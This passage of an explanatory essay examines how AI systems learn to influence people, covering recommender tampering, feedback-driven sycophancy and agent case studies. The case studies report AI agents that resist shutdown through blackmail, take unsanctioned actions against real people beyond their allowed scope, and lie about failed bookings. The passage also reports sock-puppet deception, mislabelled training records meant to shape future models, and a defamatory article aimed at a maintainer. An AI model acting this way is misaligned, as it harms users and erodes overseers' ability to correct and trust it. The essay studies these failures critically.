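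But looking only one step ahead isn't enough to prevent this influence. Suppose the newspaper's AI publishes slightly different forecasts, and training makes the better-scoring ones more common. Each score now includes the readers' response, so training will tend to push high forecasts up to 100%, even if no later score counts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that a system that maximises accuracy on each prediction separately still gains when its own forecast makes an outcome nearly certain. The objection therefore holds only if training never rewards a forecast for matching an outcome it helped to cause.

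A system trained on old records might also learn to aim for accuracy. Once people read its forecasts, it might then work out that some forecasts lead to more predictable futures. Its training could not have discouraged this, because the situation never arose. *Conditioning Predictive Models* presents this as plausible but doesn't assume that models will generally behave this way. Living people are harder to predict than dead ones, so the paper warns that highly predictable worlds aren't usually good.

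Refusing to act on forecasts of disaster is a weak safeguard, because a system could still find predictable futures that only look good. People may also have reason to act on a bad forecast even though it would be better if nobody did. If a trusted system forecasts a market crash, for example, each investor does better by selling, and their combined sales cause the crash.

One remedy is to hide forecasts from everyone during training, so that they can't affect the outcomes used to score them. Forecasts published later may then be less accurate, because they don't account for their own effect. Another remedy is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, and decide at random whether anyone sees it. This could fail because other AI systems might guess the hidden forecast, and people might act on those guesses. Developers could also use methods such as retraining, which can find a correct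 forecast without comparing outcomes. As with the newspaper, though, the result may depend on the starting point, so someone has to check whether it is acceptable.

How much a system can gain by steering people depends on how much it can change them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define a firm's performative power as the largest average change it could cause among its users by changing its algorithm. Under certain assumptions, this power limits how much the firm can improve its predictions by steering. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most performative power, personalising predictions increases that power, and two competing firms with interchangeable services have none. However, competing newspapers would give readers little protection if they all published forecasts from the same AI.

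### Would a faithful imitator be safe?

Chatbots are first trained to imitate text, most of it written by people. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even a very advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be imitating people very badly, and training reduces such errors.

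Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments to the contrary. One is that "achieve this goal in the best possible way" is a simpler rule than "achieve it as a human would", so an imitator might learn the simpler rule and seize power to be sure of success. They reply that an imitator has to fit all its data, and that human behaviour, however competent, looks nothing like taking over the world.

Another argument is that the imitator might contain a hidden planner that copies people during training and pursues its own goals later. Cohen and Hutter reply that another part of the network would have to predict what a human would do, and that the planner could only approve the prediction during training. Since the planner would add nothing to accuracy, training should gradually remove it. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, but it does explain why a hidden planner would be of little use in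 pure imitation.

The same reasoning suggests that a faithful imitator should be no more persuasive in a conversation than the people it imitates, but it could have far more conversations. If a good salesman meets 2,000 people a year and persuades one in twenty, he persuades 100 people a year. An equally persuasive program that has a million conversations a day would persuade 50,000 people a day. Human salesmen also promote competing products, so their effects partly cancel out, while copies of one program might all promote the same product. No human has controlled all of humanity, but some have gained control of a country through persuasion.

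The limit also depends on whom the system imitates. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that an exceptionally strong game of chess would most likely have come from human champions in 1990, but almost certainly from a computer in 2022. Likewise, if a model has to continue a text at a level no human writer could reach, it may predict what an AI system would write. This becomes more likely as more of the text on the internet comes from AI.

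Cohen and Hutter defend only imitation, and think some other types of AI are dangerous. A chatbot's later training on ratings or success at tasks can favour anything that raises the score, including ways of influencing people that no human has used.

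## Influence learned because people's reactions are the reward

A forecaster gains from changing people only if they act on its forecasts and its training rewards the result. A system trained on ratings, clicks or purchases has a more direct reason to influence people, because their reactions are its reward. The money assistant learned to flatter this way.

### Drawing the incentive

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, showed how to find such incentives with a causal influence diagram. In the diagram, a square stands for the system's decision, a diamond for its reward, and circles for other relevant factors. An arrow means that one thing affects another. For a recommender, the square is the choice of posts and the diamond is the number of clicks. One arrow runs directly from posts to clicks, because people click on posts that interest them. A second path runs from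 posts through the user's opinions to clicks.

The second path gives the recommender an instrumental control incentive over the user's opinions. A system has this incentive over something if it could change its reward by influencing that thing while its other effects stayed the same. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows the incentive exactly when a path runs from the decision to the reward through that thing. Both halves of the path are necessary. The opinions a user held before opening the app affect clicks, but the recommender can't change them. If its posts keep the user awake but tiredness doesn't affect clicks, the lost sleep is a side effect that doesn't change the recommender's reward.

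Developers can draw the diagram only if they know what affects what. Even a correct diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is. A path that adds one click in a million looks the same as a path that doubles the clicks.

### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) applies these diagrams to recommenders that try to maximise engagement over a long series of posts. In one example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she likes politics and Bob because his friends appear in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The diagram therefore needs a circle for users' interests, which the recommender can't observe but can still change.

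User tampering means changing a user's interests to get more engagement later. It is learnable if the recommender can raise its expected reward this way. A trained recommender exploits it if, in at least one situation, it chooses differently than it would have learned to if recommendations had no effect on interests.

Whether tampering pays depends on the horizon, meaning how far ahead rewards count. Suppose a left-leaning user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones. Each right-wing post also irritates her, which raises her chance of clicking on every later left-wing post by 2 percentage points. If the recommender shows her 30 posts, of which the first *k* are right-wing and the rest left-wing, it can expect this many clicks:

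0.1*k* + (30 − *k*)(0.4 + 0.02*k*) = 12 + 0.3*k* − 0.02*k*²

The recommender gets 12 clicks if it shows no right-wing posts. If it shows seven or eight, it gets 13.12, and the user ends up more partisan. If it shows only ten posts, *k* of them right-wing, the total is 4 − 0.1*k* − 0.02*k*², so showing any right-wing posts reduces clicks. A longer horizon strengthens the incentive to change the user because the recommender has more time to gain clicks from the change.

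Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a similar situation with 30 recommendations and five types of user, and used Q-learning to train the recommender. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their leanings and the second quarter showing them mostly right-wing content. It then switched to left-wing content, which they had become more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It gave centrists what they liked, because it couldn't polarise them.

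The researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation, so the result doesn't show that real users would react this way. The researchers do cite studies in which exposure to opposing views polarised people. More surprisingly, the recommender gained little over a crude rule that picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful one. The recommender still learned to tamper each time the researchers retrained it.

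### When two users in a hundred are enough

An incentive can also be tiny on average and strong for a few people. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users reward manipulation with an average score of 0.9, while the other 98% punish it with 0.4. Everyone gives honest answers 0.6. The chatbot's average score then depends on whom it manipulates:

- nobody: 0.6
- everybody: 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.4 = 0.41
- only the 2%: 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.606

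If the chatbot can't tell vulnerable users from the rest, it gets the most reward by being honest with everyone. If it can, targeting the 2% who are vulnerable raises its average reward by 0.006, which developers might not notice. But its reward rises by 0.3 in each conversation with a vulnerable user, and training can reinforce what works in those conversations separately from how it behaves with other users.

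Average behaviour would look almost unchanged, since 98% of users would still get honest answers. Someone who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of finding no manipulation. Someone who tested the chatbot with their own questions might never find any if the questions lacked whatever cues the chatbot uses to recognise vulnerable users.

The chatbot doesn't have to recognise vulnerable users perfectly. Manipulation raises its expected reward with any user who is more than 40% likely to be vulnerable, because at 40% the expected gain (0.4 × 0.3) equals the expected loss (0.6 × 0.2). With a better model of people, the chatbot would find more users above that threshold, so better prediction, the first condition, can make selection, the second, easier.

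### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found this kind of targeting in an experiment. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already gone through safety training, and had other language models play its users. Over several rounds, they trained it to give more of the answers these users liked and fewer of those they disliked. They used four tasks:

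- therapy-like conversations with users who wanted support for harmful plans, such as taking drugs;
- bookings in which the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error;
- advice for people who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking;
- political questions that revealed the user's own opinion.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy-like conversations, the model encouraged drug use, theft and violence. When bookings failed, it told users they had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip. It left out the drawbacks of harmful choices and agreed with even the most extreme political views. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful after this training.

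In those runs every user rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers repeated the therapy task with only 2% of users rewarding it. These users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still learned to target these users when the descriptions no longer hinted at gullibility, so other cues seem to have been enough.

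Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the problem. Even when all the users in training rewarded harmful answers, the models often scored about the same as they had before training. When only 2% of users did, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's. This is probably because the test questions didn't contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

The researchers then tried two fixes. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, in some runs as three quarters of it. This barely reduced the harm in the therapy task but improved the model's test scores, which made the problem harder to find. Second, they had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them. In the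 therapy and political tasks, the filter caught much of the overt harm, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable safeguard either. When the researchers had it write out its thoughts before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect what produces an answer, so it can't show whether the model was planning to manipulate anyone.

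### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win customers, voters and followers. The title refers to trading safe behaviour for competitive success. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts based on real products, candidates and news stories. Each time, a model wrote two versions, 20 simulated people chose between them, and training reinforced the majority's choice. In one variant, the model also learned to predict what these people thought of each version, so the training deliberately gave it a model of human responses. On average, this variant slightly outperformed the simpler one in all three tasks.

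The table gives the results for that variant. The third column shows how often the trained model beat the original with a simulated audience. The last two columns give the percentage of texts in which another model, GPT-4o, found misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for the other tasks).

| Task | Model | Contests won | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
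| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content increased in five of the six rows, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. For example, a pitch for a watch case said it was silicone, which the product description didn't mention, and a post about a bombing raised the death toll from 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased in both models.

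The relative increases sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. El and Zou report that disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 189%, which is about three more posts in every hundred. Training on audience choices favours whatever wins, and that only sometimes includes falsehood. Qwen misrepresented products more often but won hardly any more sales, while Llama's posts won more followers and contained less disinformation.

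El and Zou also tested Llama's product descriptions on people, who said which of two descriptions would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, almost exactly its success rate with simulated customers. What the model learned from simulated people therefore worked on real ones, though it is unclear from the test whether false claims contributed.

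### The GPT-4o update

A commercial product went wrong in a similar way in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

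The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this reward, together with changes involving memory and newer training data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each of those other changes had looked beneficial by itself. The ratings probably contributed, but they may not have been the only cause.

OpenAI's checks before the release failed too. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. Users' approval was part of both the reward and the test, so the test was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to win approval. Kumar and Garrabrant had warned of this loss of independence between a system and its audit.

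OpenAI said it would let problems of this kind block future releases. *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who went further and called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Even a weak preference for flattery among raters can produce a flattering model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed a standard form of training that multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(*βr*) and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here *r* is the answer's reward, and *β* is how strongly training favours higher rewards.

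Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, and agreeing earns 0.5 more reward than correcting it. Training raises the rate of agreement to 41% with *β* = 1 and to 76% with *β* = 4. If correcting the mistake earned more, training would make agreement rarer. The effect also disappears if the original model states the facts so reliably that it never agrees with the mistake.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often agreeing with the user scores higher than correcting them. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored the responses with publicly available reward models, which are programs trained to predict human ratings. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger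 set made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Training on human feedback can therefore make a model more truthful on most questions but more sycophantic on many others.

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta used the reactions of real users to train the chat characters it runs on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement. Seven of the eight versions released from July 2024 to April 2025 increased engagement in week-long trials, one of them by 19.4% on a measure of how deeply people engaged. Over the project, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%.

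A reward model trained on user traffic ranked one version higher in over 70% of comparisons, but real users engaged with that version less, and it used far too many emojis. The developers noticed and corrected this in later versions. Real users' behavior can thus expose an error in a reward model, but in this case the correction was only towards more engagement, which may or may not be good for users.

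### Are simulated users too easy to exploit?

Williams and colleagues' most alarming results come from simulated users, who may be easier to exploit than real ones. A language model playing a user follows a fixed description, whereas a real user might discover a week later that their flight was never booked, ask a friend, or switch to a different chatbot. The model may also reward things that almost no real user would. Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated feedback is not representative, and they call the setup of their advice task unrealistic.

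They reply that the danger doesn't require typical users to behave like this, because a model can learn to target the small minority who do. Everyone also shares some weaknesses, since nobody can see a hidden booking error. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on real people's judgements led models to mislead those people about factual and coding questions.

This is a good reply to the objection that the results depend on most people being gullible, but it doesn't establish that a chatbot trained on real feedback would learn to identify the vulnerable minority. Those users have to give ratings, and the chatbot has to be able to recognise them. In the example above, it needs a cue indicating that a user is more than 40% likely to be vulnerable. In the experiment, the researchers supplied such cues in the background descriptions. A chatbot that remembers months of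 conversations might have them too. OpenAI reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Removing the path through the person

One remedy is to train the system as if it could not gain reward by changing people. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if designers can't easily specify what they want for it and deliberate interference could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs may be an example. Their method scores each action by the reward it would earn if the delicate part developed as it would under some default behaviour.

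In the earlier example, the recommender's score would be calculated as if the user still clicked on 40% of left-wing posts, whatever she had seen. Showing a right-wing post would lose 0.3 clicks and gain nothing later, so the recommender would have no reason to show it. The recommender could still respond to changes it didn't plan. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' tests, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the shorter path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent trained with the new objective takes the longer path, but uses the shorter one if the person has ended up in the river by accident.

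They also tried the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where it slowed the change in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Interests still drifted, because users came to like whatever they saw, and even random recommendations had some effect. Removing the incentive is enough only if the system's unplanned effects are mild. If the posts that most interest someone also happen to radicalise them, a recommender that has no incentive to radicalise people will still do so.

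The method also needs an estimate of how people would have changed under the default, which again raises the problem of choosing a baseline. With ratings, the money assistant's compliment affects the client's feelings when she rates the advice, so developers would need to know how she would have rated the same advice without the compliment. If they could measure that rating, they could have used it as the reward from the start.

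Everitt and colleagues suggest a simpler version for recommenders, which rewards the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original interests. The system then gains no reward by changing those interests. But Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that someone who becomes interested in politics independently of the recommender would keep getting recommendations based on their old interests.

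### Penalising the change

Developers could instead subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the system changes people's preferences. Unlike a path-specific objective, this also gives the system a reason to avoid side effects. In the example with 30 posts, a penalty of 0.2 clicks for each right-wing post would lower the number of right-wing posts that maximizes the reward from seven or eight to two or three. Lowering it to zero would take a penalty of at least 0.28 clicks. A penalty on all change would also discourage useful influence, and developers would again need a baseline to tell which changes the system had caused. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that earlier work by Micah Carroll and colleagues made progress on identifying those changes, but they consider the problem unsolved.

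Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower penalty, for agreeing with a user's false belief, and derive the smallest one that prevents training from increasing such agreement. In the example where agreeing earned 0.5 more, the penalty would be 0.5, and the model would go on agreeing 30% of the time. They have not tested this penalty in training, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement. A model can endorse a belief just by choosing which facts to mention, and training might favour forms of agreement the detector misses.

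### Shorter horizons and other raters

A recommender rewarded only for the next reaction gains nothing by giving up clicks now to get more later. But a short horizon doesn't prevent flattery, which is rewarded immediately. Williams and colleagues' models learned to lie and manipulate in conversations of only one or two turns. Their attempts to train over as many as ten turns were too unstable to show whether longer planning makes this worse. *Position* (2026) argues that encouraging risky actions and echoing users' beliefs tend to score well in short-horizon evaluations. In its first explanation of the GPT-4o episode, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

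Later ratings would catch some of these failures, such as the booking that never existed or the restaurant that went bankrupt. But if a chatbot has gradually made someone dependent on it, that person may rate it very highly after a year.

Feedback from people other than the user weakens the incentive to target individuals. If a randomly chosen outsider rated each answer in the 2% example, manipulation would earn 0.41 on average and honesty 0.6, whoever the user was. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its output, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. This protection largely disappears when annotators rate their own conversations, because what they write gives the model information about them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own questions produce more sycophantic models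 than independent raters do, but they haven't tested this.

What the outsiders judge also matters. Meta relied mainly on trained annotators but asked them which reply was more engaging, so the goal was still engagement despite their independence. Annotators who judged whether a reply was good for the user would do more to discourage flattery, but they would still miss the failed booking unless the developers also showed them the tool's error message.

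## Influence as a step in an agent's plan

A system can have a reason to influence someone even if that person's reactions aren't part of its reward. Suppose the money assistant, now working as an agent, has to arrange a mortgage by Friday, and its reward depends only on whether the mortgage goes through. The agent still needs the client's approval to get that reward.

### From a goal to a message

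The argument that such an agent might manipulate her has four steps:

1. The agent has a goal, which can be as ordinary as completing a mortgage.
2. A person controls something the goal needs, such as an approval or a password.
3. The agent can predict how that person will respond to different messages.
4. It sends the message that best serves the goal.

This is an instrumental argument, because the agent wants the person's response only as a means to something else. It doesn't assume that the agent is malicious or wants power, and it applies to the many goals that require someone's cooperation. Influence becomes worrying when the message that best serves the goal isn't honest.

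Suppose completing the mortgage is worth 100 to the agent, and training has also given it an aversion to misleading people that subtracts 30 whenever it does so. If the offer is good, the client approves it 80% of the time after an honest summary and 95% of the time after one that hides the early repayment charge. An honest summary is then worth 80 to the agent and a misleading one is worth 95 − 30 = 65, so the agent is honest. But if the only offer left is a poor one, she might approve it 10% of the time after an honest summary and 60% of the time after a misleading one. Honesty is then worth 10 and misleading her is worth 60 − 30 = 30, so the agent misleads her even though its aversion hasn't changed. Good behaviour on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave when honesty is unlikely to succeed.

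The argument shows only that influence can be useful to an agent. An agent could also report that it has failed, and an aversion to dishonesty greater than 50 would have kept this agent honest.

### What would count as intent

The agent might have hidden the charge as part of a plan or by accident. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, proposed a test to tell these apart. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had the act made no difference to that outcome. In the example, misleading the client was worth 30. If she had a 60% chance of approving whatever the agent wrote, an honest summary would be worth 60, and the agent would prefer it. It therefore misled her in order to get her approval. An agent that leaves charges out of all its short summaries would write the same summary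 whether or not the omission affected her approval, so it would not have left the charge out in order to win that approval.

The simple test fails when an agent has two reasons to act and either would be sufficient. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man plants a bomb to kill two people and would have done so to kill either one alone. He would still plant it if it had no effect on one of the victims, so the simple test implies that he intended neither death. Under their full definition, he intends every outcome in the smallest set that would leave him no reason to act if those outcomes were going to happen anyway. Here, that set contains both deaths.

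This definition requires knowledge of the agent's beliefs and preferences. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a version that needs only its behaviour. They test whether the agent acts differently when the outcome is already guaranteed. They told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and it dropped hints about a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user had already mentioned bananas but carried on when the user mentioned apples, so by this test it intended the user to say "banana".

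The test can mislead because guaranteeing the outcome may also change something else that affects the agent's choice. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have led the model to recognise what the text was, or to give more weight to avoiding harm.

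*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) starts from criminal law. An agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause it, and aimed at it. The agent also intends any necessary means to that result. If the client will approve only if she believes there is no charge, an agent that aims at her approval also intends her false belief. Ashton adds oblique intent, which covers side effects the agent knows are almost certain if it succeeds. A man who blows up an airliner for the insurance money obliquely intends the passengers' deaths, even if he would be glad if they survived. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test leaves out such side effects.

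On Ashton's account, an attempt can be intentional even if it fails or was unlikely to work. But the agent itself must have foreseen the result, and an agent that puts compliments before warnings out of habit may not have done so. Ashton also allows an aim to be implicit, if the agent had an alternative that it expected to be less likely to cause the result. Taken literally, this would make almost every foreseen and avoidable side effect a direct intention, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test is more useful for finding out why an agent chose a message.

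### Blackmail and whistleblowing in simulated companies

In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published experiments on "agentic misalignment", in which models worked as agents in a fictional company. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* recounts that models from many developers sometimes took seriously harmful actions, including blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Because blackmail is a threat, it is closer to coercion than to manipulation, but it fits the four steps. The engineer controlled whether the model kept running, and the threat could work only through the engineer's expected response.

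Anthropic considered whether its later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, and concluded that the tendency came mostly from the first stage of training, on text. The later safety training was mostly chat conversations without tools, and it didn't do enough to remove the tendency in agents. If so, these models did not learn blackmail from rewards based on people's reactions.

Training on examples of a model resisting similar temptations cut the rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%, but training on versions rewritten to include ethical reasoning cut it to 3%. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in this test.

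*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a subtler case. Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic, and found evidence that the company was about to overstate a safety result. It raised the matter with managers and accepted their instruction to drop it. Then the product launched, a colleague resigned and the evidence disappeared from a shared drive. Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message.

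In its private reasoning, Atlas then listed the people who might still act, and described a junior researcher named Jenny as scared but possibly willing. It gave her the evidence, explained ways to get it to outsiders, and told her when she could naturally raise a question in an outside discussion. It also warned her that she could lose her job and said it would not ask her to sacrifice her career. Another AI model played Jenny and the other staff, with instructions never to suggest a leak.

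Lynch and colleagues interpret Atlas's reasoning as moral conflict rather than calculated manipulation. That seems fair, since Atlas mostly gave Jenny relevant evidence and told her the risks. But it turned to her because it could not act directly, and its messages made it easier for her to act instead.

### Real people in a security test

AISI's *Incident Report* (4 August 2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, which AISI ran 122 times with agents based on seven models. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are not rates of manipulation, because some of the actions targeted other AI systems and most belonged to one sustained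 effort by one agent.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, where a human maintainer had to approve it. It researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press for approval. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

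According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), who quotes AISI's technical report on his blog, the agent had apparently mistaken the project for part of its task. After a member of the public warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used a second account to claim to have checked the code independently. A summary of the agent's reasoning shows that it planned to delay the second comment so that the two would not look coordinated.

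The delay is strong evidence of intent. It contributed nothing to the code, and its only evident use was to make readers believe that a separate person had checked the code. On Ashton's account, the agent intended that false belief as a means, although the attempt failed. To apply Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, researchers could repeat the task with the code already approved and see whether the agent still invented a reviewer.

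### The maintainer who rejected an agent's code

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human who understands the code to take part in each contribution. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then researched his past work and published an article accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. Some details in the article were false, and the agent later apologised.

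The agent's anonymous operator came forward that month and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. He denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Shambaugh's follow-up post, *The Operator Came Forward*, reproduces the agent's personality file, which contains instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down, but also not to be an asshole. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually told it to reply without asking him.

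Outsiders can't check this account because the operator released no full record of the agent's activity. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI. The news site 404 Media called MJ Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and noted that people had posed as agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

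Even if the agent acted alone, its purpose is uncertain. Shambaugh believes it was trying to shame him into accepting the code, which would make the article a step in a plan. The article could also have been an imitation of the angry posts people write after a rejection. If the agent would have published it even after another maintainer had accepted the code, the article wasn't a means of getting the code accepted. This case is therefore much weaker evidence of selection than AISI's, although it happened in ordinary use and the agent's task didn't involve attacking anyone.

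### Did the test conditions produce the behaviour?

Lynch and colleagues designed the simulated scenarios to find bad behaviour and adjusted them to particular models, so they warn against reading their results as rates for ordinary use. A model may also act differently if it recognises a test. Anthropic withheld Haiku 4.5's full results on an expanded version of the blackmail test because the model had often said that it suspected a test, according to company documentation quoted by Willison. The absence of blackmail in later models is less reassuring if some of them behaved well because they recognised the scenario. Some of the earlier blackmail may also have come from models playing along with an obviously staged scenario.

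The victims in AISI's case were real, but AISI had chosen unusually permissive conditions, allowing internet access and turning off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She compares the behaviour to that of older systems that found unexpected shortcuts to the goals they were given, and thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" obscures the decisions people made.

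Her point explains the attack on software better than the deception of people. AISI states that nobody instructed the agent to deceive anyone. But nobody had told it to avoid social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and a hacking task may suggest such methods. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by exceeding its scope. Its situation then resembled that of the mortgage agent left with one poor offer. The faulty prompt isn't a complete explanation, though, because agents also exceeded the scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, models also used manipulative techniques without being explicitly told to.

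AISI also can't say when the agent understood that its targets were real. Anthropic examined this question after separate incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. It edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the situation was real, and Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. A model can therefore behave this way without believing that its targets are fictional, though that belief may have contributed in AISI's case. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack.

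Scheming is when AI systems covertly pursue aims their developers don't share. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises much of the research on it for describing striking behaviour without a proper control condition. In one well-known study, for example, researchers had instructed or trained models to hide their abilities, so the results may show only that models tend to follow instructions. The criticism applies to the blackmail rates and to single transcripts. A suitable control, based on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, would be to run the same scenario with the outcome already settled and compare the messages.

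### Playing a familiar part

Stories about machines that fight to stay switched on are common in the text that models learn from. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic believes that the blackmail originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and self-preserving. On this view, a model that threatens an engineer is continuing a well-known plot and has no wish to survive.

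Shambaugh replies that a burglar does a householder the same harm whether he is a career criminal or only trying out the role. That is true, but the explanation still matters for prevention. If stories contributed to the behaviour, different stories might reduce it. Anthropic found that training on fiction about well-behaved AI, together with documents about the values it wants Claude to have, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

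Role-play also explains some cases better than others. A model may copy a threat from a film, but in AISI's case the agent changed its approach when someone objected and timed a comment for the impression it would make. It may have learned to act like a con artist from its training text, but it chose messages for their effect on people, which is what selection requires. The maintainer would not have endorsed the agent's goal, and presumably AISI would not have either.

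### Do the aims outlast the task?

An agent that deceives someone to finish a task may have no further use for that person afterwards. In its own incidents, Anthropic found that the models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, except for some that tried to end the task. AISI likewise attributes the agent's actions to the challenge AISI had set. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which studies scheming, told Scientific American that the science is too immature to show whether such behaviour is inevitable.

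An agent's aims can have lasting effects even if they end with its task. One of AISI's agents left behind accounts and instructions that later agents working on the same challenge found and used. OpenAI researchers described agents that had shared information on an improvised message board for weeks and re-created it after the company deleted it. An effort can therefore continue across many agents if each has a similar task and finds what earlier ones left behind.

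There is also some evidence that models have preferences about what happens after a task. Lynch and colleagues showed models records of another model refusing on ethical grounds, and asked them to label whether it had followed its operator's instructions. When the prompt said that records labelled "non-compliant" would serve as negative examples in training, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly labelled 74% of the refusals "compliant". When the prompt reversed the consequence, so that the "compliant" label would discourage refusals, it wrongly labelled 3%. Reversing the consequence provides a control that a single transcript lacks, and the result suggests that the model chose labels partly for their effect on future models.

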